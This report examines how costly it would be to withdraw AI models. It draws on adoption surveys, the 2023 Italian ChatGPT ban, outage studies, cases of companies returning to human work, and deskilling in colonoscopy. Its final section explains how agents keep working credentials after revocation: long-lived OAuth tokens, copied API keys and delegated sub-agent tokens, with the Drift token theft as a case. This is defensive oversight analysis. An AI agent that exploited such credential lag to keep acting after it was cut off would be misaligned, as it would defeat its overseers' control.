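The sceptics are probably right about most banks today, but that is a poor reason to wait. The Financial Policy Committee began watching cloud companies in 2018, but regulators did not start overseeing one until July 2026. Designating an AI developer would be much faster now that the law exists. Banks would still have to write and test exit plans, which is easier while their staff remember how to do the work.

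## How deeply AI is built into economic activity

Financial regulators ask banks which of their AI systems are critical, but for the rest of the economy, statistical offices and AI companies mostly publish figures on how many people use AI. High usage does not prove that AI has become impossible to withdraw, because people can use a tool constantly and still hardly miss it when it is gone. The best evidence on what people would lose without AI comes from a national ban and from service outages.

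### Exposure, use and dependence

A job is exposed to AI if AI could do some of its tasks. Use means that people have AI do those tasks, and dependence is how much they would lose if someone took the AI away.

Estimates of exposure came first and are the highest. Eloundou and colleagues estimated in 2023 that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 per cent of American workers, and at least half the tasks of 19 per cent (cited in Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*). The March edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (2026), a regular study of what people do with Claude, comes closer to measuring actual use. It found that in 49 per cent of occupations, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. A small minority of workers in each occupation could account for this, so it doesn't show that half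 of all workers use Claude.

How often people use a model can be a poor measure of how much they depend on it. Suppose staff at the hospital from the earlier sections ask a model 3,000 times a day to tidy up their emails, and the pharmacy asks a model four times a day to check chemotherapy doses for children, a job that a specialist did until she retired. The provider's records would show 750 times as much use for the emails. Losing the email model would make the emails a little clumsier, but if the hospital lost the model that checks doses, four children a day would wait for treatment while it looked for someone qualified to do the check.

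### What the usual indicators count

The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share that had at 17 to 20 per cent between December 2025 and early May 2026. The share was just over 21 per cent for the second quarter as a whole, according to TechInformed's account of a government working paper.

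The share is rising, but the long-term trend can't be read directly from the chart because the survey question changed. On 17 November 2025 the bureau switched from asking about AI "in producing goods or services" to asking about "any business function", as the writer Dror Poleg notes beside his chart of the series. A bakery that used AI to write its adverts but not to make its bread could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share grew by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025 under the old question.

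Estimates of AI use also depend on whether one counts firms or people. About 18 per cent of firms used AI around the end of 2025. These firms employed 32 per cent of workers, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper. In a separate survey of individuals that Allen cites, about 41 per cent said they used generative AI for work. These figures help estimate how many people a withdrawal would affect, but not how severely, because a firm counts as a user whether it would lose an hour's work or have to close.

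User numbers are an even worse measure of dependence. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people three days after its release, when hardly anyone could have come to depend on it.

Revenue is a better measure, since paying customers presumably expect to get more from a model than they pay for it. But losing the model could harm them by far more than the amount they pay. The hospital might pay a few euros a month for the chemotherapy checks and be unable to treat children without them. Customers can also spend a lot on a model they don't depend on much. Meta and Microsoft asked staff to use less Claude, probably because the companies' own tools could take over some of the work. And when a provider cuts its prices, its revenue may fall while its customers build the model deeper into their products.

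If an AI model is withdrawn, people who worked with its help can carry on more slowly, but tasks they delegated to it entirely may stop. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude as automation, where the user delegates the task, or augmentation, where the user works through it with Claude's help. According to Anthropic, automation made up about half of conversations in its chat service in the September 2025 report and 45 per cent that November. By February 2026, augmentation had risen slightly to 53 per cent, according to PPC Land.

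Companies that connect their own software to Claude through the API delegate much more. Anthropic classified 77 per cent of their use as automation in September 2025. PPC Land reports a sharp fall by February 2026, but attributes it to a change in how workflows were classified. Anthropic changed its methods again in its June report, so this series has breaks too. A delegated task may also be unimportant, like sorting newsletters, and many assisted tasks are urgent.

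Agents are the extreme case of delegation, and figures on them are scarce. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, cites an estimate that one agent, Claude Code, wrote about 4 per cent of the commits on GitHub. GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code, and a commit is a saved set of changes. A count of firms that run agents would mix a few that rely on them with many that could easily switch them off, since hardly any of the British financial firms with agents had given them broad autonomy.

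None of these indicators measures dependence, because the people collecting them don't observe what users can do without AI. Asking users is not a reliable substitute, because they can misjudge how much AI helps them. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes a 2025 METR trial in which experienced programmers were 19 per cent slower with AI but believed it had sped them up. METR then started a second trial but could not get reliable results, partly because many developers refused to work without AI in the comparison group. Their refusal shows a strong preference for AI, but it doesn't show whether they would produce much less without it.

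### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users in the country. Access returned on 28 April, after OpenAI responded to the complaints. ChatGPT was only four months old then, and people mostly used it by typing questions into a chat window, so the episode is a poor guide to how much people depend on AI now. But it is one of the few times a government has removed a popular AI tool from a whole country and later let it return.

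Economists studied the ban by comparing changes in programmers' public GitHub activity in Italy with changes in nearby countries that still had ChatGPT. For example, if activity fell by 8 per cent in Italy and 3 per cent in France over the same days, they would attribute 5 percentage points of Italy's fall to the ban and the rest to causes that affected both countries.

Kreitmeir and Raschky published a first analysis within three weeks, covering over 8,000 professional users in Italy, Austria and France. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a finished piece of software fell by about half in the first two working days, then returned to normal. This result is weaker than it sounds, because only 2.4 per cent of these users released anything on a given day and broader measures of output did not change significantly. Use of Tor, a network that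 hides a user's location, rose during the ban, as did searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make an Italian user appear to be elsewhere. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that programmers had lost time getting round the ban.

Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), in which they followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at the first four working days. They found no general fall in output. Experienced programmers did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs, while less experienced ones were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two days. One explanation is that ChatGPT made many coding mistakes at the time and beginners were slow to spot them. Programmers could also still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant based on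 OpenAI's technology, as well as rival chatbots.

The third study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), covers the whole ban. It compared Italian programmers with similar ones in France and Portugal over 16 weeks: eight before the ban, four during it and four after. The total number of new projects, commits and proposed changes to other people's code fell by 6.4 per cent among the Italian programmers during the ban and was back to normal once access returned. They also took up 8.4 per cent fewer new programming languages, though that estimate is less certain.

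A fall of 6.4 per cent over four five-day weeks equals about 1.3 days of normal work per programmer. This average includes programmers who had never used ChatGPT. If only a quarter had been using it, and the others were unaffected, the users' activity would have fallen by about 26 per cent. A commit can be one corrected letter or a month's work, so nobody knows how much useful software was lost.

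The long study is a better guide to withdrawal than the four-day one, which is too short to show much about work that takes weeks. But it doesn't establish how fast people adapted. Compared with the last week before the ban, activity was 8 per cent lower in the first week, 3 per cent in the second, 1 per cent in the third and 7 per cent in the fourth. Each figure has a margin of error of several percentage points, so activity may have recovered and then fallen again, or it may have stayed lower by a steady amount, with the differences between weeks due to noise.

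### What stopped during outages

AI services break down often enough that researchers can study the outages as small withdrawals. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a register of outages since January 2025. It includes 709 that affected software developers and lasted between one hour and a day, with an average of between three and four hours. They occurred at 17 companies that train their own models, and at least one of these companies was having such an outage about one-seventh of the time.

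Wu compared these dates with activity on Ethereum, a public ledger on which people trade digital currencies. Many traders there use bots, which buy and sell automatically to profit from small price differences. The ledger records when a new bot is released and every trade it makes, so Wu could study how an outage affected people's writing of bots separately from how it affected the bots' operation.

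When OpenAI's or Anthropic's developer services were down for eight hours, the number of traders releasing a new bot fell by a third that day. It was 18 per cent below normal the next day and 34 per cent below the day after, then 23 per cent above normal on the fourth day as delayed work came through. Over the four days, releases were about 15 per cent below normal, a loss of about 60 per cent of one normal day's releases. The four-day estimate is very uncertain, ranging from almost no loss to about 30 per cent.

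The bots already running traded as usual, except that forced sales of borrowers' collateral fell sharply in the outages Wu examined. These sales depend on price movements, and Wu could not establish what caused the drop.

Wu's study is a preprint by a single author, and the ledger does not record who uses AI. But the same traders released other kinds of software at the normal rate during the outages, which makes it less likely that the outages just fell on slow days. If the result is right, software written by a withdrawn model would keep running, and its owners would find out how much they depended on the model when they next needed to change that software.

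Workers can also keep some of what they gained from AI after losing access to it. Wu cites a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) in which customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept up their faster pace when it went down, apparently because they had learned better routines from it. In other settings, people may lose skills instead, which would make withdrawal more disruptive.

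In the study of ChatGPT outages that the FSB cited, share trading fell more for companies that had just published news, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). That suggests some investors used ChatGPT to digest announcements, but it doesn't show whether they lost money by trading less.

One of the least measured AI outages so far occurred on 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down at once. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called this unusual. ChatGPT failed shortly before 11 a.m. Eastern time. OpenAI blamed a routing error, and xAI blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. ChannelNews' *AI Outage* found no confirmed evidence of a shared cause. All three services were fully back by 3.38 p.m., according to the International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

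The 340,000 reports in that headline are complaints about ChatGPT made to a tracking website. Nobody seems to have published how much work people lost or how many switched to another model. Switching would have failed for some of them. Cursor, a programming tool that offers models from several companies, had problems because Claude and Grok were both failing. Claude Opus 4.8, the fallback for Fable's users in June, returned errors along with the newer Opus 5. Customers who had prepared for one model's withdrawal by choosing another from the same provider were therefore no better off that morning.

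### From an adoption rate to a withdrawal loss

An adoption rate can feed into an estimate of withdrawal loss, but only together with a productivity gain and a recovery time. Let a be the share of a company's normal output that people produce with AI, and g the gain, so that they produce 1 + g with AI for every 1 they would produce without it. Losing AI then costs them g/(1 + g) of their current output. If output recovers in a straight line over T working days, the average loss during that time is half the initial loss, and the total, in days of the company's normal output, is

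$$L = a \times \frac{g}{1+g} \times \frac{T}{2}$$

Suppose a fifth of a company's output involves AI, and AI makes the workers who produce it 25 per cent more productive, close to the gain Wu cites from experiments with programmers. If the AI is withdrawn, those workers' output falls from 125 units to 100, a drop of 20 per cent. If it recovers steadily over 60 working days, the loss equals 30 days at the full drop, so the company loses 0.2 × 0.2 × 30 = 1.2 days of output.

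Changing one input at a time gives an idea of which matters most:

| Input | Low value | Loss (days) | High value | Loss (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output that involves AI | 18% | 1.1 | 41% | 2.5 |
| Productivity gain | 25% | 1.2 | 180% | 3.9 |
| Recovery time | 5 working days | 0.1 | 150 working days | 3.0 |

The shares are the survey figures for firms and for individual workers, which only roughly approximate a share of output. The high gain comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 programmers in which successive AI tools raised the number of commits by 180 per cent. That figure overstates the gain in useful output, because the increase was only 30 per cent at the release stage. The recovery times are those of the hospital with a tested standby model and, roughly, the Pentagon.

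Over these ranges, recovery time changes the loss thirtyfold, while the other two inputs change it two- or threefold. If the gain were close to zero, as METR's 2025 trial suggests it can be, the loss would be small however long recovery took. Otherwise, a company that wants to know its withdrawal loss would learn more from timing one switch to its fallback than from another survey of how many staff use AI.

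The formula also assumes that people who lose AI go back to their old pace. At the hospital, the number of letters would drop by 60 per cent, because most of the secretaries have left. A drop of that size, instead of 20 per cent, would triple the company's loss to 3.6 days. No one could predict the larger drop from a productivity gain measured when the secretaries were still there.

### Short interruptions and permanent removal

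All this evidence comes from interruptions that lasted between an hour and four weeks, and most of the people affected could expect the service to come back. After a few months, permanent removal might cause a lower daily loss than any outage. Few companies hire staff or sign a contract with a rival provider because a model is down for an afternoon. They wait, as Wu's traders apparently did, and lose output in the meantime. If they knew the model was gone for good, they would start replacing it the same day.

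There are also reasons to expect a lasting, worldwide withdrawal to be worse. Wu's traders made up part of their lost work on the fourth day because the AI had returned. Their old bots kept trading through the outages, but exchanges keep changing, so a bot that nobody updates will gradually stop making money. Support staff who learned good routines from an assistant may forget them, or leave and be replaced by people who never learned them. Italian programmers could turn to VPNs and Copilot, but VPNs would not help in a worldwide withdrawal, and Copilot might also be withdrawn if several providers' models had the same fault.

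Whether an outage overstates or understates the daily cost of permanent removal probably depends on what people can use instead. If they have a rival model or trained staff, losses should shrink as they adapt. If they have neither, losses grow, because people can postpone work for a day but not for a year. The Italian figures cover the longest interruption, but they don't show which effect is larger, even for programmers in 2023.

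Outages are therefore most useful for finding out which work stops at once. They reveal much less about recovery time, which matters most in the calculation above. To measure recovery time, a company could take AI away from a few randomly chosen teams for three months and record their weekly output, but it would need teams willing to take part. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, to get developers to work without AI at all.

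## Whether human work can be restored after AI has replaced it

When users lose a model and have no other model to use, people have to do the work. The human fallback consists of the people who could take over from a model within a given time, the skill and records they would need, and an organisation that still has roles for them. A company can lose one of these and keep the others for years.

### What has to survive

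The former staff are usually the first thing that becomes hard to get back. A hospital secretary who lost her job last week might return if asked, but within a few months she will probably have another job, and some of her older colleagues will have retired.

Skill tends to last longer than that, at least in people who had plenty of it. *Ontological deskilling*, an article on clinical expertise, summarises an account of skill loss in which doctors get worse at a task after handing it to a machine because they no longer repeat it or have their mistakes corrected. An experienced doctor can recover the skill with practice, but a trainee who started after the AI was introduced may never have learned it. The number of people who can do the task therefore falls with each retirement, even if nobody forgets how.

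Records survive, but they go out of date. The hospital's instructions for secretaries might list wards that have closed and omit newer medicines. Some of what the secretaries knew, such as which family doctors want a phone call as well as a letter, was probably never written down.

A hospital can dismantle the organisation behind its secretaries' work in a single budget round by giving their office to another department, cancelling the dictation software and abolishing the supervisor's post. Even former secretaries who want to return then have nowhere to work.

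Suppose the hospital needs six secretaries to produce the 120 letters a day that its doctors can't write themselves. Recruiting them takes 12 weeks, and training takes another six because there is nobody left to learn from. Finding desks and buying dictation software takes eight weeks, but the hospital can do that while it recruits. Over the 18 weeks, or 90 working days, before the secretaries are ready, it sends 90 × 120 = 10,800 fewer letters than normal, which is more than the 8,400 it would lose while waiting for a rival model. If it had kept the dictation software and moved two of the old secretaries to reception, they could have produced 40 letters a day from the first day, and the loss would have been 90 × 80 = 7,200 letters.

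### Companies that brought people back

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, froze hiring in 2023 and set out to replace as many staff as possible with AI. In 2024 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the workforce had shrunk from 3,800 to 2,000. Gizmodo reports that he attributed this to "natural attrition", not layoffs. In February 2024 the company announced that its chatbot, developed with OpenAI, was handling two-thirds of customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff (Fortune, 2024).

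By May 2025 Klarna was recruiting people for customer service again (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight in its decisions and that the result was "lower quality", as quoted by Customer Experience Dive. The change came about 14 months after the chatbot announcement and roughly two years after the hiring freeze.

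Klarna doesn't appear to have brought back the people who had left. It was testing an "Uber-type" arrangement for remote workers, who would eventually replace its outsourced agents, according to McKay in *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy*. Some of the new recruits would therefore replace other people, and the chatbot would stay in use. *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* (Mousicos, 2025) reports that Siemiatkowski denied the company was reversing its position on AI.

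The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision to cut jobs much faster. At the end of July 2025, it said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, ITPro reports. About three weeks later, the bank admitted to Information Age that it had been wrong to think it no longer needed those jobs. The bank explained that its original assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", as quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*.

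The bank's own figure should have raised doubts. If 45 people each work 37.5 hours a week, 2,000 calls would fill their time only if each call took about 50 minutes. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that the Finance Sector Union, citing its members, also disputed that calls had fallen at all. The union had taken the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal and expected its next hearing on 25 August, four days after news of the reversal. The bank may therefore have changed course as much because of the dispute as because of the workload.

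The bank let the affected staff choose between keeping their jobs, moving to other roles and leaving. It could offer them their old jobs because it had hardly begun to dismantle the team, so this was closer to cancelling a cut than to restoring human work. Broker Daily's *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (2025) reports that 90 jobs were under threat in total, so the reversal seems to have covered half of them. The bank doesn't appear to have withdrawn the voice bot.

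Neither company had to do all the work without AI. The Pentagon staff who went back to searching datasets by hand in early 2026 came closer to that, but they were still employed and already knew how to use Excel. None of these cases shows how long it would take to rebuild a team that had been gone for two years.

### Why fewer reversals could be good or bad news

A reversal happens only if a company regrets replacing its staff and can still afford to bring people back. If reversals become rarer, AI may be doing the work better, or companies may be stuck with it. Suppose 1,000 companies replace staff with AI each year:

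| | Companies that regret it | Share of these that can afford to go back | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| Later, if AI has improved | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Later, if going back costs more | 200 | 25% | 50 |

The number of reversals falls by half in both later cases. But 50 companies are stuck with a change they regret if AI has improved, compared with 150 if going back has become more expensive.

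To tell whether companies kept the AI because it worked well or because going back would cost too much, a researcher would need data on those companies. Complaints, errors and repeat calls would show whether the AI was doing the job well. Job adverts that stayed open for months, or quotes from outsourcing firms, would give an idea of the cost of going back. The researcher could also ask managers whether they would take their old team back if it cost nothing. If many said yes but few had done it, cost would be the more likely explanation. Managers who ordered the cuts might not admit to regretting them, so the researcher would need to check their answers against the complaints.

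Another test is to compare companies that cut staff three years ago with companies that cut staff last year. Both groups can buy the same models at any given time. If they get similar numbers of complaints but the first group returns to human work less often, better AI can't easily explain the difference.

The count can also fall because there are fewer cuts to reverse, or because more companies shrink as Klarna did, by not replacing people who leave. Those companies have no redundancies to cancel, and outsiders may never hear that a team has gone.

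### What colonoscopy shows about losing skill

Companies seldom test what their staff can still do without AI. Some of the best measurements of this come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the camera's video. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

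Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date determined whether the system was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Their detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5.

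Nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI or go without it, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the doctors may have been more tired or had less time. He also doubted that people with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

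The patients differed too. Budzyń and colleagues still found a drop after adjusting for age and sex. But Zhou (2025), in a review for American specialists called *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remained. She also notes that nobody reported how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

The examinations with AI in the second period are another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of them, which is also below the 28.4 per cent from before they had any AI. Either the doctors had got so much worse that the AI couldn't make up for it, or something else lowered the rates both with and without AI. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

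For a time this study was almost alone. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of doctors losing skill in no other. Then a Norwegian trial tested something much closer to a withdrawal. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 doctors work without AI, then with it, then without it again, over 5,013 examinations. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 millimetres across:

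| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The trial could have missed a small loss of skill, especially among the less experienced doctors, three of whom did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The less experienced doctors had also gained well over a year of practice since the first phase, which might have hidden some loss.

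Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' work without AI, those doctors were still using it on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Perhaps doctors pay less attention while they are used to having help and recover once they know it has gone. That would be encouraging for anyone planning to withdraw AI, though the Norwegian doctors had each done only 134 examinations with it on average.

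In both countries the doctors also kept handling the camera and searching the bowel themselves, while the hospital's secretaries stopped typing letters altogether. A colonoscopy study can show what happens to people who work with an AI assistant for a few months, but it's weak evidence about people whose whole job AI has replaced.

### Programmers who did not want to go back

Skilled people may also be unwilling to work without AI. For its second trial, METR recruited 57 developers starting in August 2025, including ten from its first trial. The developers had a median of ten years' experience, so they knew how to program without AI. Before starting a task, they submitted it to METR, which decided at random whether they could use AI.

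Many others refused to join the trial, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who did join said they had kept some tasks out of it because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Another finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which it thinks put some people off.

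Developers from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the new recruits 4 per cent less, but both margins of error include zero. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most were missing. Evidence is therefore scarcest for the developers who may depend most on AI, as it is for the companies that can't afford a reversal.

Declining a side job at 50 dollars an hour is much easier than refusing to do one's main job. If an employer lost its AI, most of its programmers would presumably complain but keep working. Some might leave for a competitor that still had a model, though that risk would be smaller if the model were withdrawn everywhere.

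### Staying in practice

The obvious remedy is to have people do some of the work without AI. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy comes close to recommending this in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues). It wants hospitals to track detection rates before, during and after the introduction of AI. It adds that hospitals might need a "washout period" without AI to see what doctors can do alone, and could remove the system if it did harm. These are expert opinions, because the society found too few prospective studies to grade the evidence. Nobody has established how much practice without AI would be enough.

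Tracking is also slow. By the standard formula for comparing two percentages, a centre would need about 800 examinations without AI in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop as large as the Polish one. The Polish centres each did about 200 in three months before they introduced AI, so at that rate one centre would need a year of work without AI before the introduction and another year after it. Hospitals could detect a drop sooner by pooling their figures, but they would learn little about any one doctor.

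If AI helps doctors find adenomas, having them practise without it means that some patients' adenomas will be missed. Zhou cites a summary of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients with AI and 36.7 per cent without. On those figures, if a hospital did 100 of every 1,000 examinations without AI to keep its doctors in practice, about eight patients would go home with adenomas that the AI would have helped to find. At Zhou's own hospital, a three-month trial found no significant difference, and the unit stopped using the system, which was easy because the doctors had lost nothing they needed.

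Airline pilots rehearse failures in simulators, where a mistake hurts nobody. Doctors could practice similarly on recorded examinations, though recordings would not exercise their handling of the camera. How often doctors would need this practice is unknown, and the frequency that works for pilots may not suit them.

For letters, the hospital could run a simple drill in which staff write them without a model one day a month. They would fall 120 letters behind, and the model could clear the backlog the next morning. The drill would test the records and the organisation as well as the people. If the dictation software no longer opened, or nobody could find the template for kidney patients, the hospital could fix the problem while it still had the model.

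## Revoking the permissions and credentials of AI agents

A hospital that goes back to writing letters by hand must also make sure that the AI has stopped sending them. If a model only drafts text, its provider can stop it by refusing requests. An agent takes actions through software tools, so it also holds credentials (accounts, keys or tokens) that let it act in other computer systems. These credentials can still work after the model is withdrawn. When Notion moved its customers' agents from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8 in June 2026, the agents presumably kept all their access.

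### How an agent gets its power to act

Suppose the hospital buys an agent that arranges follow-up care by booking clinic appointments and ordering taxis for patients who cannot travel alone. The language model inside it only produces text, such as an instruction to book a patient for Tuesday at ten. Other software turns the instruction into a request to the clinic's calendar, which accepts only requests with a valid credential.

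The hospital could give the agent its own account, as it would a new secretary. It could also give the agent an API key, a long string of characters that works for anyone who has it, often until somebody cancels it. Or a doctor could let the agent act on her behalf through OAuth, a widely used standard for delegating access. She logs in and approves a list of permissions. A program called an authorisation server then issues an access token, which the agent sends with every request. This token typically lasts minutes or hours. The agent usually also gets a refresh token, which lasts much longer and lets it get a new access token when the old one expires.

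OAuth matters for AI because the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools and data, uses it as the main way to authorise agents, according to a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026).

Some people give an agent their own password. NIST warned against this in an August 2026 blog post because it makes it hard to establish whether the person or the agent did something, according to the Japanese outlet @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*. It also makes revocation clumsy, because the person has to change their password to cut off the agent, and that may cut off other software that uses the same password.

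Agents can also pass work on to other agents. The hospital's agent might have a second agent handle the taxis and give it a copy of its own token, which would let the second agent do everything the first one can. It is safer for the first agent to ask the authorisation server for a new token that covers only taxis. The server then has a record of what each agent received.

### What happens when an administrator revokes access

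At 9 a.m. an administrator at the hospital clicks "revoke". The authorisation server cancels the agent's refresh token and stops issuing it new access tokens. But the agent still has the access token it received at 8.55, which is valid for an hour.

Many services check such tokens without contacting the server that issued them. The token carries a digital signature and an expiry time, and the calendar software checks both. This is fast and works even when the server is down, but the calendar keeps accepting the agent's token until 9.55. The calendar could instead check every request with the server, which would stop the agent almost at once. But every request would then have to wait for a reply, and no bookings would go through if the server failed. As a compromise, the calendar could store each reply for five minutes.

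API keys cause a different problem, because people copy them. A programmer may have pasted the agent's key into a settings file, and a colleague may have copied the file to a test machine. If the administrator deletes the key from the agent's settings, the copy on the test machine still works. The administrator has to cancel the key at the service that issued it, which disables every copy.

The administrator may be unable to revoke the taxi agent's access directly. If the taxi firm issued the agent's key, only the firm can cancel it, so the hospital has to phone the firm and wait. Even after the key is cancelled, taxis the agent has already ordered for Friday will arrive unless somebody cancels them too.

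### The worst-case delay

Token lifetimes can add up when agents get tokens from one another. Suppose the hospital's agent coordinates three others, and the authorisation server will exchange any unexpired token for a sub-agent's token without checking whether an administrator has revoked it:

| Agent | Gets its token by using | Token lifetime | Last possible request after the order |
|---|---|---|---|
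| Coordinator | The doctor's approval | 60 minutes | 1 hour |
| Letter agent | The coordinator's token | 15 minutes | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| Booking agent | The coordinator's token | 30 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Taxi agent | The booking agent's token | 8 hours | 9 hours 30 minutes |

In the worst case, the coordinator receives a new token just before the order. It uses that token to get one for the booking agent in the last second before it expires, and the booking agent does the same for the taxi agent. If ℓᵢ is the lifetime of agent i's token, the longest possible delay is

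$$D = \max_{\text{branches}} \sum_{i \in \text{branch}} \ell_i$$

The delay here is 60 + 30 + 480 = 570 minutes. Cutting the lifetime of the coordinator's token to five minutes would save less than an hour, while cutting the taxi agent's to 15 minutes would reduce the delay to 105 minutes.

The hospital could also have the server check for revocation before every exchange. Nobody would then get a new token after 9 a.m., and the longest delay would be eight hours, because the taxi agent's existing token may still be valid for that long. If no token may outlast the one used to obtain it, everything stops within an hour. If the taxi agent has a permanent key, the delay has no upper limit, because the key works until somebody cancels it.

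### Four quantities to measure

An administrator can only revoke the access of agents that somebody knows about, so the first quantity to measure is the share of agents with a known owner, a named person responsible for them. If 38 of the 40 agents on the hospital's list have owners, but its system logs show requests from 60 agents, the true share is 63 per cent, not the 95 per cent calculated from the list. A survey of managers will probably overstate the share, because they can only report on agents they have heard of.

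The share of credentials that are short-lived, say expiring within an hour, is easy to compute but can mislead. If 57 of 60 credentials expire within an hour, the other three still determine the worst case. The hospital should therefore also report the lifetime of its longest-lived credential and what that credential allows.

For an agent, the equivalent of the time to withdraw a model is the time from the revocation order to the last accepted request. Only accepted requests count, since a cut-off agent may keep sending requests that fail. The hospital should not measure this on a quiet night, when the agent may have nothing to do and so seem to stop at once. It could have the agent send a harmless request every minute, much as Willison did with Fable.

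The last quantity is the number of actions that nobody can undo. If the taxi agent orders six taxis an hour for nine and a half hours, the hospital has 57 unwanted orders. It can cancel most of them but will have to pay for the taxis that have already set off. An email containing a patient's diagnosis is worse, because the hospital cannot make the recipient forget the diagnosis. Since some actions are harder to undo than others, the hospital has to decide how hard an action must be to undo before it counts as irreversible. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) includes the legal, financial and political costs of undoing an action as well as the physical ones.

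### The theft of Drift's tokens

In August 2025 hundreds of companies had to revoke, at about the same time, the credentials of Drift, an AI chatbot from the software company Salesloft that answered visitors on corporate websites. Drift held OAuth tokens for its customers' accounts at other services so that it could pass on sales leads. The main such service was Salesforce, where companies keep customer records. Thieves obtained the tokens from Drift's cloud environment, according to a later Salesloft update that CyberScoop quoted. Although the thieves were people, cutting them off took the same steps as cutting off an AI agent.

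Attackers stole data from Salesforce accounts between 8 August and at least 18 August, according to Google's account of the attack, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers".

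Salesloft seems to have acted quickly once it noticed the attack, since reports date its first alert to 19 or 20 August. It had taken 11 or 12 days to notice the thefts, and much longer to notice the intrusion that led to them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that investigators traced the intrusion to a period between March and June. Nobody has published the hour of the revocation order or of the last request that Salesforce accepted, so the delay between them is unknown.

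The first revocation also covered too few of Drift's connections. Drift connected to 58 outside tools, by CyberScoop's count, but Salesloft at first thought only Salesforce customers were affected. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thieves had also used Drift's email tokens to read messages in a few Google accounts on 9 August. Google revoked those tokens and told Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised.

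Customers learned of the theft in stages. On 20 August, Salesloft told them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). According to PagerDuty's *Salesloft Drift Data Breach* (2025), Salesloft told PagerDuty of a security issue on 20 August and of an attack on 23 August, then on 27 August recommended further steps for customers who managed their own connections. Workday also found out on 23 August, then disconnected Drift and cancelled its tokens.

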